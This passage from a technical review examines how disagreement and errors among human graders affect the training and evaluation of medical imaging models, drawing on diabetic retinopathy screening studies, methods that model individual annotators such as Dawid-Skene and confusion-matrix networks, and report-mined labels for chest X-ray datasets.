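The 1,665,151 training photographs came from 238,610 people and had EyePACS grades, ophthalmologists' grades or both. EyePACS graders give each eye a single grade based on three photographs, and Krause and colleagues attached that grade to all three. A photograph could therefore be labeled "moderate" even if the only hemorrhage was outside its frame. Errors like this should do little harm to the model's top answer, because nothing in the photograph predicts them. The model learned to predict the EyePACS grade and the ophthalmologists' grade as separate outputs, so the two kinds of grade did not have to be interchangeable.

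The tuning set of 3,737 adjudicated photographs was only 0.22% the size of the training set. Krause and colleagues used the adjudicated grades to choose between versions of the model that differed in image resolution, learning rate or architecture, and to set the thresholds for each grade. They never adjusted the model's parameters to fit the adjudicated grades.

The test set had 1,958 new EyePACS photographs, of which 1,813 were clear enough to grade. Three retina specialists, ophthalmologists with further training in retinal disease, adjudicated them in face-to-face meetings. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs for comparison. A retina specialist then reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the panel's and recorded the likely reason for each difference.

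The scale's written definitions are ambiguous in places, and at first each specialist drew the lines between grades somewhat differently. Through their meetings, they gradually settled on more exact definitions and disagreed less. All three said they had worked more precisely than doctors usually do in the clinic.

They also became better at recognizing artifacts. A defect in a camera's lens leaves the same mark on many photographs, and the mark can look just like a microaneurysm. Someone who grades one photograph at a time is unlikely to notice that several patients seem to have the same dot in the same place.

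### What the votes had missed

By the panel's final grades, 210 of the gradable photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The table gives each reader's errors at that cutoff. The counts for individuals are calculated from the sensitivities and specificities that Krause and colleagues published, and the other counts come from their tables of grades.

| | Missed (of 210) | Referred without moderate disease (of about 1,600) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weighted kappa |
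|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist alone | 38–54 | 11–14 | 74–82% | 99% | 0.82–0.91 |
| Retina specialists' majority vote | 25 | 10 | 88% | 99% | 0.91 |
| Each ophthalmologist alone | 50–53 | 14–40 | 75–76% | 98–99% | 0.80–0.84 |
| Ophthalmologists' majority vote | 34 | 31 | 84% | 98% | 0.87 |
| Majority vote of all six | 32 | 8 | 85% | 99.5% | not reported |
| Model | 6 | 123 | 97% | 92% | 0.84 |

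Before discussion, a majority of the specialists had found no disease in 22 of the 144 photographs that the panel later graded moderate, and in 58 of the 125 it graded mild. Adjudication raised the majority's grade for 97 photographs and lowered it for 16, so specialists who read alone mostly err by missing signs of disease.

The number of missed cases does not by itself prove that the readers shared their errors. Given the three specialists' sensitivities, their majority vote would miss about 13% of referable cases if their errors were independent, and it actually missed 12%. For the ophthalmologists, the expected rate is 15% and the actual rate was 16%. Three readers are too few to distinguish shared errors from independent ones, as in the 90/10 example. The vote of all six missed more cases than the specialists' vote, but the way ties were counted could explain that. With independent errors,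 the six-reader vote would miss about 3% of cases if every tie counted as referable and about 15% if every tie counted as healthy, and it actually missed 15%.

Missed microaneurysms explained 69 of the 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority and the panel (36%), and in 63 of these the ophthalmologists' grade was too low. Another 39 (20%) involved image artifacts, and in 33 of these the ophthalmologists' grade was too high, mostly because they had mistaken the artifact for a lesion. Each kind of error mostly pushes the grade in one direction, so adding more readers of the same kind would not remove it. Confusion between microaneurysms and hemorrhages accounted for another 30 disagreements (16%), but it made the grade too high 14 times and too low 16 times, so it should do less harm to a model that pools many labels.

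As in the 90/10 example, a low threshold can detect microaneurysms that most graders overlook, if some graders notice them. Krause and colleagues set their thresholds low enough to benefit from this. The model classified only 7 of the 125 mild photographs as disease-free, compared with 58 for the specialists' majority vote and 67 for the ophthalmologists'. It also wrongly detected disease in 122 of the 1,478 healthy photographs. Lens artifacts may account for some of these errors, since the ophthalmologists often mistook such artifacts for lesions.

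Adjudication can also miss lesions, because the specialists discussed a photograph only if their grades differed. When all three overlooked a lesion, the photograph entered the reference standard as healthy.

### Six missed cases and 123 unnecessary referrals

The model missed 6 referable cases, and the ophthalmologists' majority missed 34. The model found 28 more cases but wrongly referred 92 more people, or about three for each additional case. Of the 123 people it referred unnecessarily, 75 had mild disease and 48 had none.

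The gap is partly due to the choice of operating point. Krause and colleagues chose thresholds to reach a target sensitivity on the tuning images, and the human readers referred much less readily. Human readers also differ from one another in how readily they refer. In a 2011 study, *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, English graders of three levels of seniority read the same 80 eyes. Even among the most senior, some referred readily, while others missed more disease but raised few false alarms.

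A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the model's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold, which makes it possible to compare skill separately from the choice of threshold. A reader whose point lies below the curve is less sensitive than the model at the same false-positive rate. Krause and colleagues drew these curves for four cutoffs, from mild to proliferative disease, and judged the model roughly on par with individual ophthalmologists and specialists at all four. The model therefore seems to miss fewer cases mostly because its threshold is lower.

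Weighted kappa also depends on the thresholds, so it doesn't settle the comparison either. The model's 0.84 is within the range of the six individual readers. It differed from the panel by two or more grades on 56 photographs, 53 of which it graded too high. Such large errors lower weighted kappa heavily, so the model would probably have had a higher kappa with thresholds chosen for agreement instead of sensitivity.

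The retina specialists' scores are biased upward because their own opinions helped form the panel's answer. The specialist with a kappa of 0.91 may have been the most accurate of the three or the most persuasive. The ophthalmologists were not on the panel, so the fairest summary is that the model matched individual ophthalmologists rather than surpassing them. This is still notable for a model that learned largely from a routine screening service's grades.

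### How the majority vote hid an improvement

The 2016 model reduced every photograph to 299 × 299 pixels, so a microaneurysm may cover one pixel or less. Krause and colleagues used 779 × 779 pixels, which gives each lesion nearly seven times as many. This should help most with mild disease, where microaneurysms are the only sign.

Higher resolution raised the AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against adjudicated grades, but the gain was only about 1% when measured against the specialists' majority vote on the same photographs. An earlier version of the paper reports a rise from 0.930 to 0.986 against adjudicated grades and no clear effect against the vote. A team that had only the votes might have decided that higher resolution was not worth the extra computing.

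The gain didn't show up against the vote because the vote had labeled 80 of the 335 diseased photographs healthy, 58 of them mild and 22 moderate. When the higher-resolution model began to detect disease in those photographs, its correct answers were counted as false alarms. For moderate or worse disease, where the vote misses a smaller share of cases, the improvement appeared against both reference standards. Higher resolution alone raised the AUC for these cases by 0.026 against the vote and by 0.018 against adjudicated grades.

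Krause and colleagues credit the small set of adjudicated tuning images with much of their progress. Against adjudicated grades, the AUC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 for the 2016 design to 0.986 for the final model. But the final model had far more training data, sharper images and a newer architecture, so the increase does not show how much the adjudicated images contributed. The researchers left it to later work to measure how much a model would gain from training directly on adjudicated grades.

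### Whether another panel would agree

Specialists who refine the definitions as they go could end up with their own version of the scale. The close match between remote and in-person panels in the study by Ali and colleagues is the best evidence that this is not a large problem. The remote specialists reviewed the disputed photographs when convenient and passed them to the next person until they all agreed. Two of the four remote panels also filled in a form about the individual features of each image, and they needed fewer rounds to agree.

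The panels' kappas are very high, all above 0.9, but weighted kappa gives little weight to one-grade differences, including the one between mild and moderate, which determines who is referred. In Krause and colleagues' study, the specialists' majority vote had a kappa of 0.91 with the panel's final answer and still missed 12% of the referable cases. Two panels with a kappa of 0.94 could therefore disagree on a fair number of referrals.

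Remote work can also reduce the influence of a senior or forceful colleague. When Duggan and colleagues had readers adjudicate chest X-rays, they hid the readers' identities from one another and randomized their order each round. They limited the number of rounds and settled any remaining disagreements by majority vote. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study in Thailand's national screening program, two specialists took turns revising their grades. If they still disagreed after each had graded the image three times, a senior specialist decided alone. Papers call all of these procedures adjudication, although a vote or one person's opinion may decide the hardest cases.

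The amount of disagreement to adjudicate depends on the readers' training. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish retina specialists with no specific training in grading disagreed completely on 28 of 670 eyes.

Discussion among graders cannot recover information missing from the photograph. Optical coherence tomography, which scans the retina in cross-section, shows macular edema directly. The Thai study had only photographs, so its adjudicated answers for edema are expert opinions about an indirect sign.

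### Screening programs in Thailand, India and England

The Thai study compared Krause and colleagues' model with people who routinely grade these photographs. Each of the country's 13 health regions supplied one grader, either an ophthalmologist or a trained nurse or technician, who graded photographs from that region. In detecting moderate or worse disease, the graders had a combined sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 98%, and the model had 97% and 96%. Individual graders' sensitivities ranged from 41% to 91%. The model's sensitivity was higher than the local grader's in nearly every region, and in the one region where it was lower, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

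These numbers depend on the assumption that a grade was correct whenever the model and the local grader agreed. To check this, the researchers had the panel adjudicate a random 5% of those photographs, 1,250 in all. The panel disagreed with the shared answer on 3.8% of them, or about 48. Extending that rate to the whole set lowered the model's sensitivity from 97% to 86% and the graders' from 73% to 61%, so the model's lead hardly changed. The model and the graders had apparently been missing some of the same disease, which could not be detected by examining only the cases where they disagreed. The corrected figures are rough, because each of those 48 photographs stands for about 20 others. The panel also tended to choose the more serious grade in ambiguous cases.

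At the threshold for moderate disease, the model failed to refer 18 of 398 photographs with proliferative disease, and the graders failed to refer 56. Most of the model's misses showed inactive scar tissue or the marks of earlier laser treatment without new vessels. Human readers can also disagree about treated eyes. In Krause and colleagues' test set, the ophthalmologists' majority grade and the panel's grade were four grades apart on one photograph because of laser scars.

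Google's system later went into routine use at Aravind Eye Hospitals in southern India, where it has screened more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the system's grades for a random sample of 4,537 patients from 2019 to 2023 with grades adjudicated by three US ophthalmologists. For severe or proliferative disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system graded four such cases as moderate, so those patients still received referrals. Only about half of the photographs it graded severe or proliferative received one of those grades from the ophthalmologists. It rejected 21% of photographs as ungradable, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13%.

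Brant and colleagues included only photographs on which all three ophthalmologists reached consensus, which removes some of the hardest ones and probably makes the system look better. They also had no human comparison group, so their results show that accuracy held up in routine use but don't show whether the system grades better than people. Their list of earlier studies suggests that prospective tests, which follow new patients as they arrive, are somewhat harder. Sensitivity was between 89% and 93% for moderate or worse disease in a prospective study at two Indian sites, and 91% for sight-threatening disease in one in Thailand. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes the system as matching retina specialists in a prospective Thai study.

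Other companies' systems vary much more. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on 1.2 million photographs from a London screening program. They had invited 25 companies, including Google, which did not take part. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 84% to 99%. The systems flagged between 4% and 61% of people with no visible retinopathy, and the most sensitive system also had the highest false-alarm rate. In India, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* found an even wider spread, with sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%.

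Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that the eight systems did as well as or better than the program's first-line graders on moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease. The systems flagged between 96.7% and 99.8% of moderate-to-severe cases, while the first-line graders marked 95.4% as referable. But a system's positive result meant only that it had found some retinopathy or could not assess the images. By that looser criterion, the graders caught 99.4%. The reference standard, which was the program's final human grade, also favored the graders. More senior graders review only 10% of the cases in which the first grader sees no disease, so when a first-line grader missed disease, the miss usually became the final grade.

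Some systems still miss many cases of mild disease. In October 2026, *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reported on a system in a diabetes service that flagged all 25 patients with moderate disease but missed 75 of 160 with mild disease. With only 25 referable cases, the true sensitivity for referable disease could be as low as 86%. The system also flagged 24% of the people without referable disease, so only 9% of the patients it flagged for any reason had referable disease.

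In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. In the preceding trial of 900 primary-care patients, the system had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity for more than mild retinopathy. Researchers have since tested such systems on millions of photographs. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* pointed out in 2026 that most of this evidence still measures diagnostic accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

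## Modeling 31 eye doctors separately instead of averaging their grades

The 2016 retinal model learned from pooled grades, without a record of which doctor gave which grade. Guan and colleagues, who also ran the digit experiment, tested whether adding that record would improve a model. Their training set had 126,522 retinal photographs, most of them from the 2016 study, with grades from 54 doctors. Two doctors who graded the same photograph agreed on its grade, out of five possible grades, only 55.4% of the time. Doctors who graded a photograph again later gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time.

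Different doctors disagreed in 44.6% of comparisons, and doctors disagreed with themselves in 29.3%. If the two figures are comparable, about two thirds of the disagreement would remain even if one doctor had done all the grading, and the other third comes from lasting differences between doctors. For example, one doctor may call every doubtful red dot a microaneurysm, while another assumes it is dust on the lens. These habits are noise to a network trained only on pooled grades, because how strictly a photograph is graded depends on who happened to grade it.

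### One network with 31 outputs

The baseline network learned the doctors' average opinion. If two doctors graded a photograph "mild" and one graded it "moderate", the network learned to give "mild" a probability of two thirds and "moderate" one third.

Guan and colleagues replaced the single output with 31. Thirty of them each represent one doctor who graded at least 1,000 photographs, and the last represents all the other doctors together. Each output gives its own probabilities for the five grades, but all 31 share the network that extracts features from the photograph. If doctors 4 and 17 graded a training photograph, training compares output 4 with doctor 4's grade and output 17 with doctor 17's, adds the two penalties, and adjusts only those two outputs and the shared network. For a new photograph, the model averages the predictions of all 31 outputs, so it estimates what 31 graders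 would have said even though only a few doctors graded each training photograph.

In a second stage, they froze the network and learned how much weight to give each output in the average. For each training photograph, the target was the average grade from the doctors who had graded it, and the prediction was a weighted average of the outputs for all the other doctors. An output therefore could not gain weight by reproducing a grade it had been trained on.

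A doctor whose mistakes differ from the others' can earn a high weight this way. Suppose the outputs for doctors A, B and C are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 1. A and B tend to make the same errors (a correlation of 0.9), and C's errors are unrelated to theirs. The weights that minimize the variance of the combined error are about 49% for C and 26% each for A and B, because A and B provide largely the same information. If C's error variance were 1.5, C would still have the largest weight, 39%, whereas weighting each doctor by accuracy alone would give C the smallest.

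The second stage is trained to predict other doctors' grades, so doctors get more weight when their outputs help predict their colleagues' grades. If most of the group overlooks faint microaneurysms, a doctor who reliably finds them will look like a poor predictor.

### Results on 3,547 adjudicated photographs

Three retina specialists adjudicated the test photographs. Guan and colleagues removed from the training data all grades by doctors who had also graded test photographs, so the model couldn't gain by learning those doctors' grading habits. The table gives averages over ten training runs, and its last two columns concern moderate or worse disease.

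| What the network learned | Wrong grade | AUC | Specificity at 97% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged opinion | 23.83% | 0.971 | 79.6% |
| Labels re-estimated from each doctor's apparent reliability | 23.74% | 0.970 | 80.0% |
| Separate doctors, equal weights | 21.86% | 0.973 | 81.8% |
| Separate doctors, learned weights | 20.58% | 0.975 | 82.7% |
| Separate doctors, weights that vary with the image | 20.63% | 0.974 | 82.5% |

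With learned weights, the model gave about 730 photographs the wrong grade, compared with about 845 for the averaged opinion. At 97% sensitivity, it would wrongly refer 173 of every 1,000 people without referable disease instead of 204. These are useful gains from data the developers already had, but a simpler change helped more. Training the baseline on all five grades, instead of on a yes-or-no label for moderate disease, raised its specificity at 97% sensitivity from 63.1% to 79.6%.

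Guan and colleagues let the weights depend on the image to make use of each doctor's strengths, such as experience with a particular camera. This didn't help, and they suggest that their doctors were too similar for it to matter. There may also have been too little data to learn such fine distinctions. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) found that when labeled data were scarce, methods that let an annotator's error pattern vary from one example to the next did much worse than methods that kept it fixed.

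The study does not report any individual doctor's error on the test photographs, so none of these results compares the model with its labelers. Xu and colleagues' upper limit on the average labeler's accuracy, U, allows a rough comparison. For 54 doctors who agree with one another 55.4% of the time, U is √[(1 + 53 × 0.554) ÷ 54], or 75%, and the best model matched the panel on 79.4% of photographs. If both figures came from the same photographs, the model would be better than the average doctor. But the test photographs were probably easier, because about half of them came from the same source as the tuning photographs, for which 73% of the labels were "no disease", compared with 51% in the training set.

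### Estimating the readers' errors and the truth together

The method in the second row of the table belongs to an older family. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true condition. The model gives each observer a confusion matrix, a table of the probability that the observer will give each answer for each true answer. For a yes-or-no finding, the matrix reduces to the observer's sensitivity and specificity. It carries more information than a single accuracy figure, since an observer who misses disease and one who raises false alarms can be equally accurate. *Understanding the Essence* (2025), on combining annotators' labels, reports that methods with full matrices generally do better.

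If the true answers were known, computing the matrices would only require counting. If the matrices were known, Bayes' theorem would give the probability of each true answer. The EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm starts with a guess at the truth and alternates between the two calculations until the numbers stop changing. For a yes-or-no finding, the probability that a photograph shows disease, given everyone's readings, is

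P(disease) = p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

where p is the share of photographs that show disease, a is the probability of these readings if the photograph is diseased, and b is their probability if it is healthy. The method finds a and b by multiplying together the probabilities of the individual readings. That is correct only if the readers' errors are independent once the truth is fixed.

Suppose three readers look at ten photographs. Three photographs have obvious lesions, two each have a single faint red dot that is a real microaneurysm, and five are healthy. Readers A and B overlook faint dots, and reader C makes no mistakes.

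| Photographs | A | B | C | Estimated P(disease) at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with obvious lesions | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 with a faint dot | No | No | Yes | 33% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 5 healthy | No | No | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The starting guess for the chance that a photograph is diseased is the share of readers who said yes. By that guess, 3 + 2 × ⅓ = 3.67 photographs are diseased, so p is 0.367. A and B each found 3 of the 3.67, so their sensitivity is 82%, and C's is 100%. The remaining 6.33 photographs count as healthy. C called 5 of these healthy, so C's specificity is 79%, while A and B have 100%.

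The second half of the round uses these figures to re-estimate the probability that each photograph shows disease. If a photograph with a faint dot shows disease, A and B missed the disease and C found it, so p × a = 0.367 × 0.18 × 0.18 × 1 = 0.012. If the eye is healthy, only C was wrong, so (1 − p) × b = 0.633 × 1 × 1 × 0.21 = 0.133. The probability of disease is 0.012 ÷ (0.012 + 0.133), or 8%.

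A and B each miss 40% of the disease and C is perfect, but the estimates soon settle on A and B being perfect and C having a specificity of 71%. Starting from a better guess wouldn't solve the problem. The ten sets of readings are about 29 times more probable under the wrong estimates than under the true values, because two independent readers would rarely miss exactly the same photographs. The method therefore treats the error that A and B share as the truth and counts C's correct readings of those photographs as false positives.

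### Mammograms, breast MRI and biopsy results

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, replaced the single p in this calculation with a classifier's estimate for each image, based on the image's features. The algorithm retrains the classifier in each round on the current estimates of the truth. They tested the method on 2,115 suspicious regions in mammograms with biopsy results, using five simulated radiologists, two good and three poor. The classifier's AUC was 0.913, compared with 0.882 for one trained on the majority vote and 0.915 for one trained on the biopsy results.

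The method did so well because it gives good readers far more influence. It calculates a reader's weight as ln[sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] + ln[specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)]. The best simulated radiologist, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, has a weight of 5.1. One of the poor ones, with 57% sensitivity and 62% specificity, has a weight of 0.77, so seven such readers are needed to outweigh the best one.

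The simulated radiologists made independent errors by design. Raykar and colleagues also had four real radiologists' readings of 75 breast lesions on MRI, again with biopsy results. The estimated labels had an AUC of 0.944, barely above the 0.937 of a simple vote. In the simulation, the AUCs had been 0.991 and 0.962. The classifier trained by their method still did better than one trained on votes, with an AUC of 0.879 against 0.828. Only 28 of the lesions were malignant, so these differences are uncertain.

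Raykar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption doesn't hold in general, since almost all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer. The same reasoning applies to cancers that almost all of them miss. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, extend the Dawid-Skene model by giving each item its own difficulty. In the example above, a difficulty term could explain why A and B missed lesions in the same photographs. It couldn't by itself show that they had missed anything, because the readings would be the same if C had twice mistaken dust for a lesion.

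### Confusion matrices inside the network

*Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) built the matrices into a neural network, so that the classifier and the matrices are learned in one training run. The network estimates the probability of each true class, and each annotator's matrix converts these estimates into probabilities for the label that annotator would give. Training compares only the converted probabilities with the recorded labels. On new images, the model leaves out the matrices and uses its estimate of the true class.

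This estimate can be wrong even if the model matches the labels, because the network could learn the annotators' mistakes itself instead of leaving them to the matrices. To discourage this, Tanno and colleagues added a penalty on the diagonal of each matrix, which holds the annotator's probabilities of being right. The penalty pushes training to attribute as much of the confusion to the annotators as the labels allow. They prove that this recovers the true matrices if the network fits the annotators' label patterns exactly and if, averaged over annotators, each label is more likely for images in its class than for images in any other class. The proof also assumes that each annotator's errors depend only on the true class. They list this assumption as a limitation, since most disagreement arises on difficult images.

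They tested the method on photographs of everyday objects with four simulated annotators, whose labels were right only 45% of the time. It classified 81.2% of images correctly, compared with 60.1% for Guan and colleagues' weighted network and 52.3% for a network trained on majority votes. The test favored their method because one simulated annotator consistently gave classes the wrong names. A confusion matrix can map those labels back to the correct classes, while a weighted average can only reduce their influence. This ability is less useful for eye doctors who differ mainly in strictness.

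Medical tests of the approach have mostly avoided the disputed images. Tanno and colleagues trained a heart ultrasound model on labels from less experienced sonographers and two non-experts, and tested it only on images where the three most experienced sonographers agreed. In *Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints*, Jamaludin, Windsor and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to MRI scans of the joints between the spine and the pelvis. Two readers had each read the training scans in up to three sessions, so the model had matrices for readers, individual sessions and the consensus. Its AUCs were between 0.85 and 0.99 for five kinds of lesion, including on patients from two clinical trials that it had not trained on.

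In one of those trials, one reader marked fatty lesions in 42% of the regions and another marked them in 91%. The model's AUC for fatty lesions was 0.95, but the test used only the 5,853 regions on which all three readers agreed, about half of them. How the model would do on the other half is unknown, and modeling the readers' differences should matter most there.

### Predicting several experts' outlines

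Much of the recent work is on segmentation, where experts outline a lesion or organ and the model learns to do the same. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) traces models that imitate individual experts to Guan and colleagues. *DiffOSeg* (2025) first learns the consensus and then each expert's style. *Probabilistic Modeling of Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation for Diversity and Personalization* (2025) describes a model that can produce either a range of plausible outlines or the outline a particular expert would draw.

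*Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) describes each annotator with only two numbers, a bias μ and a variance σ² around a shared reference outline. The probability that an annotator includes a given pixel is

Φ[(τ + μ) ÷ √(1 + η² + σ²)]

where τ is the model's reference score for the pixel, η² is the uncertainty of that score, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a pixel exactly on the reference boundary (τ = 0), with no uncertainty or variance, an annotator with a bias of 0.5 includes it 69% of the time and one with a bias of −0.5 includes it 31% of the time.

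The formula depends only on the sum τ + μ. If every annotator draws lesions too large, the model fits the labels equally well whether it attributes the extra size to the annotators or to the lesions.

### When one label per image discards information

Pooling is the right response to disagreement when a doctor has overlooked something visible. Guan and colleagues' gains, measured against an adjudicated panel, suggest that much of the disagreement in their data came from such oversights. The same may be true of stomach endoscopy images. In *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach*, a model trained only on images whose labels a group of trainee gastroenterologists agreed on scored 87.1 on macro F1 (a measure of accuracy that counts all classes equally, with a maximum of 100). The best model trained on one annotator's labels scored 84.8, despite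 having more training images.

In other cases, no reader has made a mistake. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) concerns gaps and overlaps in published grading schemes. A photograph that falls into a gap has no correct grade until someone sets a rule. A photograph may also contain too little information to settle the question, as with macular edema. Then the best possible output is a probability, and labeling the photograph "yes" or "no" for training overstates the certainty.

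It can be hard to tell from the labels alone which of these has happened. *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* reports that, on average, more than a third of the hand-marked lesions were marked by only one of three senior retina specialists. A lone mark could be a lesion that the other two missed, a false alarm, or something that only one specialist considers worth marking. Having the same specialists read the images again would help, because a careless miss should often disappear on the second reading, while a difference in criteria should persist.

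When experts disagree this much, voting can discard a large part of the data. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025), three pathologists outlined detailed features in each of 1,015 images of prostate tissue. For 13.6% of the tissue pixels, the vote had no single winner, so a model trained on votes could not use them. The alternative was to train on soft labels, which record the share of pathologists who chose each feature.

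The researchers then grouped the predicted features into three broader tumor patterns and measured how well each model's regions overlapped with the pathologists', on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common patterns equally. The model trained on soft labels scored 0.625 and the one trained on votes scored 0.168. This was an extreme case, and on the detailed features the model trained on votes did only slightly worse. When Mittmann and colleagues trained models directly on the three broad patterns, for which 97.5% of pixels had a clear majority, soft labels and votes worked about equally well.

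Soft labels did not solve the problem of detecting the rarest findings, such as comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue inside tumor glands. Pathologists need to note it when they judge a patient's risk, but usually only one of the three pathologists marked a given area as comedonecrosis. The model gave it some probability, but never enough to make it the most likely feature, so a display that shows only the most likely feature would not show it.

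Majority votes also make a model's stated confidence misleading. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the images to which it assigns 70% confidence. Developers often adjust a finished model's confidence using a set of labeled images. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines this adjustment when the labels are majority votes. In its artificial example, 70% of annotators give one answer for a group of images and 30% give another, so the majority vote is always the first answer. Adjusting the model to the votes cut its calibration error from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against votes, but raised it from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against randomly chosen annotators.

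Tao and colleagues found that adjusting the model with one randomly chosen annotator's answer per image worked as well as using the full distribution of answers. A hospital that keeps each reader's original grades, not just the final vote, would already have the data for this adjustment. But the study's medical tests used simulated disagreement, so the size of the benefit with real doctors is uncertain.

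Even a model that perfectly predicts the distribution of opinions does not give the probability of disease. A biopsy can usually settle whether a skin lesion is malignant, but Tao and colleagues treat dermatologists' disagreement on that question as uncertainty that nothing can reduce. A model calibrated to the readers in the 90/10 example would give patients with hard-to-see disease only a 30% chance of having it.

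## CheXNet and its successors: chest X-ray models trained on labels mined from reports

The methods for modeling individual readers need images that several people have graded, but a hospital's archive of chest X-rays usually has only one written report per examination. Since 2017, developers have used software to turn hundreds of thousands of these reports into training labels. A label can be wrong because the radiologist missed or left out a finding, or because the software misread the report.

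### How ChestX-ray14 got its labels

In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) described a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They later expanded it to 112,120 images and 14 findings under the name ChestX-ray14. A radiologist drew boxes around findings on 983 of the images. Software took the labels for the rest from their radiology reports.

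Suppose a report contains this sentence: "Cardiomegaly is present, the lungs are clear of consolidation or pleural effusion, and a faint density at the left base may represent pneumonia." The software first searches for disease names and maps each one to a standard medical term. It finds cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and pneumonia.

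It then works out which of these the radiologist thought were present. Older tools looked for words such as "no" or "clear" and treated the next few words as negated, so they could miss the last item in a long list. Wang and colleagues' software analyzes the grammar of the sentence instead. Consolidation and pleural effusion both depend on "clear of", so a rule marks both as absent, however long the list is. Another rule treats "may represent" as a sign of uncertainty, so the software discards pneumonia too. Only cardiomegaly remains, so the image gets a 1 for cardiomegaly and a 0 for the other 13 findings.

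A label of 0 for pneumonia can mean that the radiologist ruled it out, didn't mention it, or suspected it. A model trained on these labels can't distinguish the three cases.

To check the software, two annotators marked the findings in 900 of the hospital's reports. The software found 94.4% of the positive findings, and 94.4% of its positive labels were correct. On a public set of reports from Indiana, the figures were 85.0% and 89.8%. Only 44% of the pneumonia labels in that set were correct, though, judging from the percentages, there were only nine. These figures come from comparing the software's labels with the reports, so they don't count anything the radiologist missed or left out.

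The software can also fail on ordinary wording. One sample report that Wang and colleagues printed describes the lungs as "clear without infiltrate or effusion" but is labeled "infiltration".

### Labels for uncertain findings

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, kept the uncertain mentions. Their dataset has 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Their labeler searches only the impression, the part of the report that summarizes the key findings, for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled.

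It checks for some expressions of uncertainty before it checks for negation. The order matters for a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air that has leaked into the space around a lung). If the negation rules came first, the rule that treats anything after "exclude" as absent would mark the pneumothorax as negative. The table shows what the two methods would do with the invented sentence.

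| Finding | Wording | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | "is present" | 1 | Positive |
| Consolidation | "clear of" | 0 | Negative |
| Pleural effusion | "clear of" | 0 | Negative |
| Pneumonia | "may represent" | 0 | Uncertain |
| Pneumothorax | Not mentioned | 0 | Blank |

Radiologists often hedge in their reports. In the CheXpert training set, 4,576 studies have a positive label for pneumonia and 15,658 have an uncertain one. A labeler that discarded uncertain mentions would lose 77% of the studies in which the radiologist at least raised the possibility of pneumonia.

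The developer still has to decide how to treat uncertain labels during training. Irvin and colleagues tried ignoring them, counting them as negative, counting them as positive, replacing them with an earlier model's predictions, and treating them as a separate class. They scored the resulting models against the majority vote of three radiologists on 200 studies. For atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), counting uncertain labels as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.811 for counting them as negative. For consolidation, counting them as positive gave the lowest AUC of the five methods, 0.899, although the differences between methods could have been due to chance.

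Irvin and colleagues think a common phrase, "atelectasis versus consolidation", explains the contrast. The labeler marks both findings as uncertain, but the radiologists who looked at the images usually chose atelectasis. An uncertain label can therefore mean "probably" for one finding and "probably not" for another, so no single rule for uncertain labels suits both.

### Language models as labelers

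In 2020, a labeler called CheXbert replaced the hand-written rules with a language model. *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?* (2025) describes it as more accurate than the rules on CheXpert data. By 2025, researchers were using much larger, general-purpose language models. The model in *CLEAR* (2025) improved average accuracy on positive findings by 15.8% over earlier labelers. Its advantage was even clearer for negative findings, which radiologists often report indirectly. For example, "lungs are clear" rules out consolidation without naming it.

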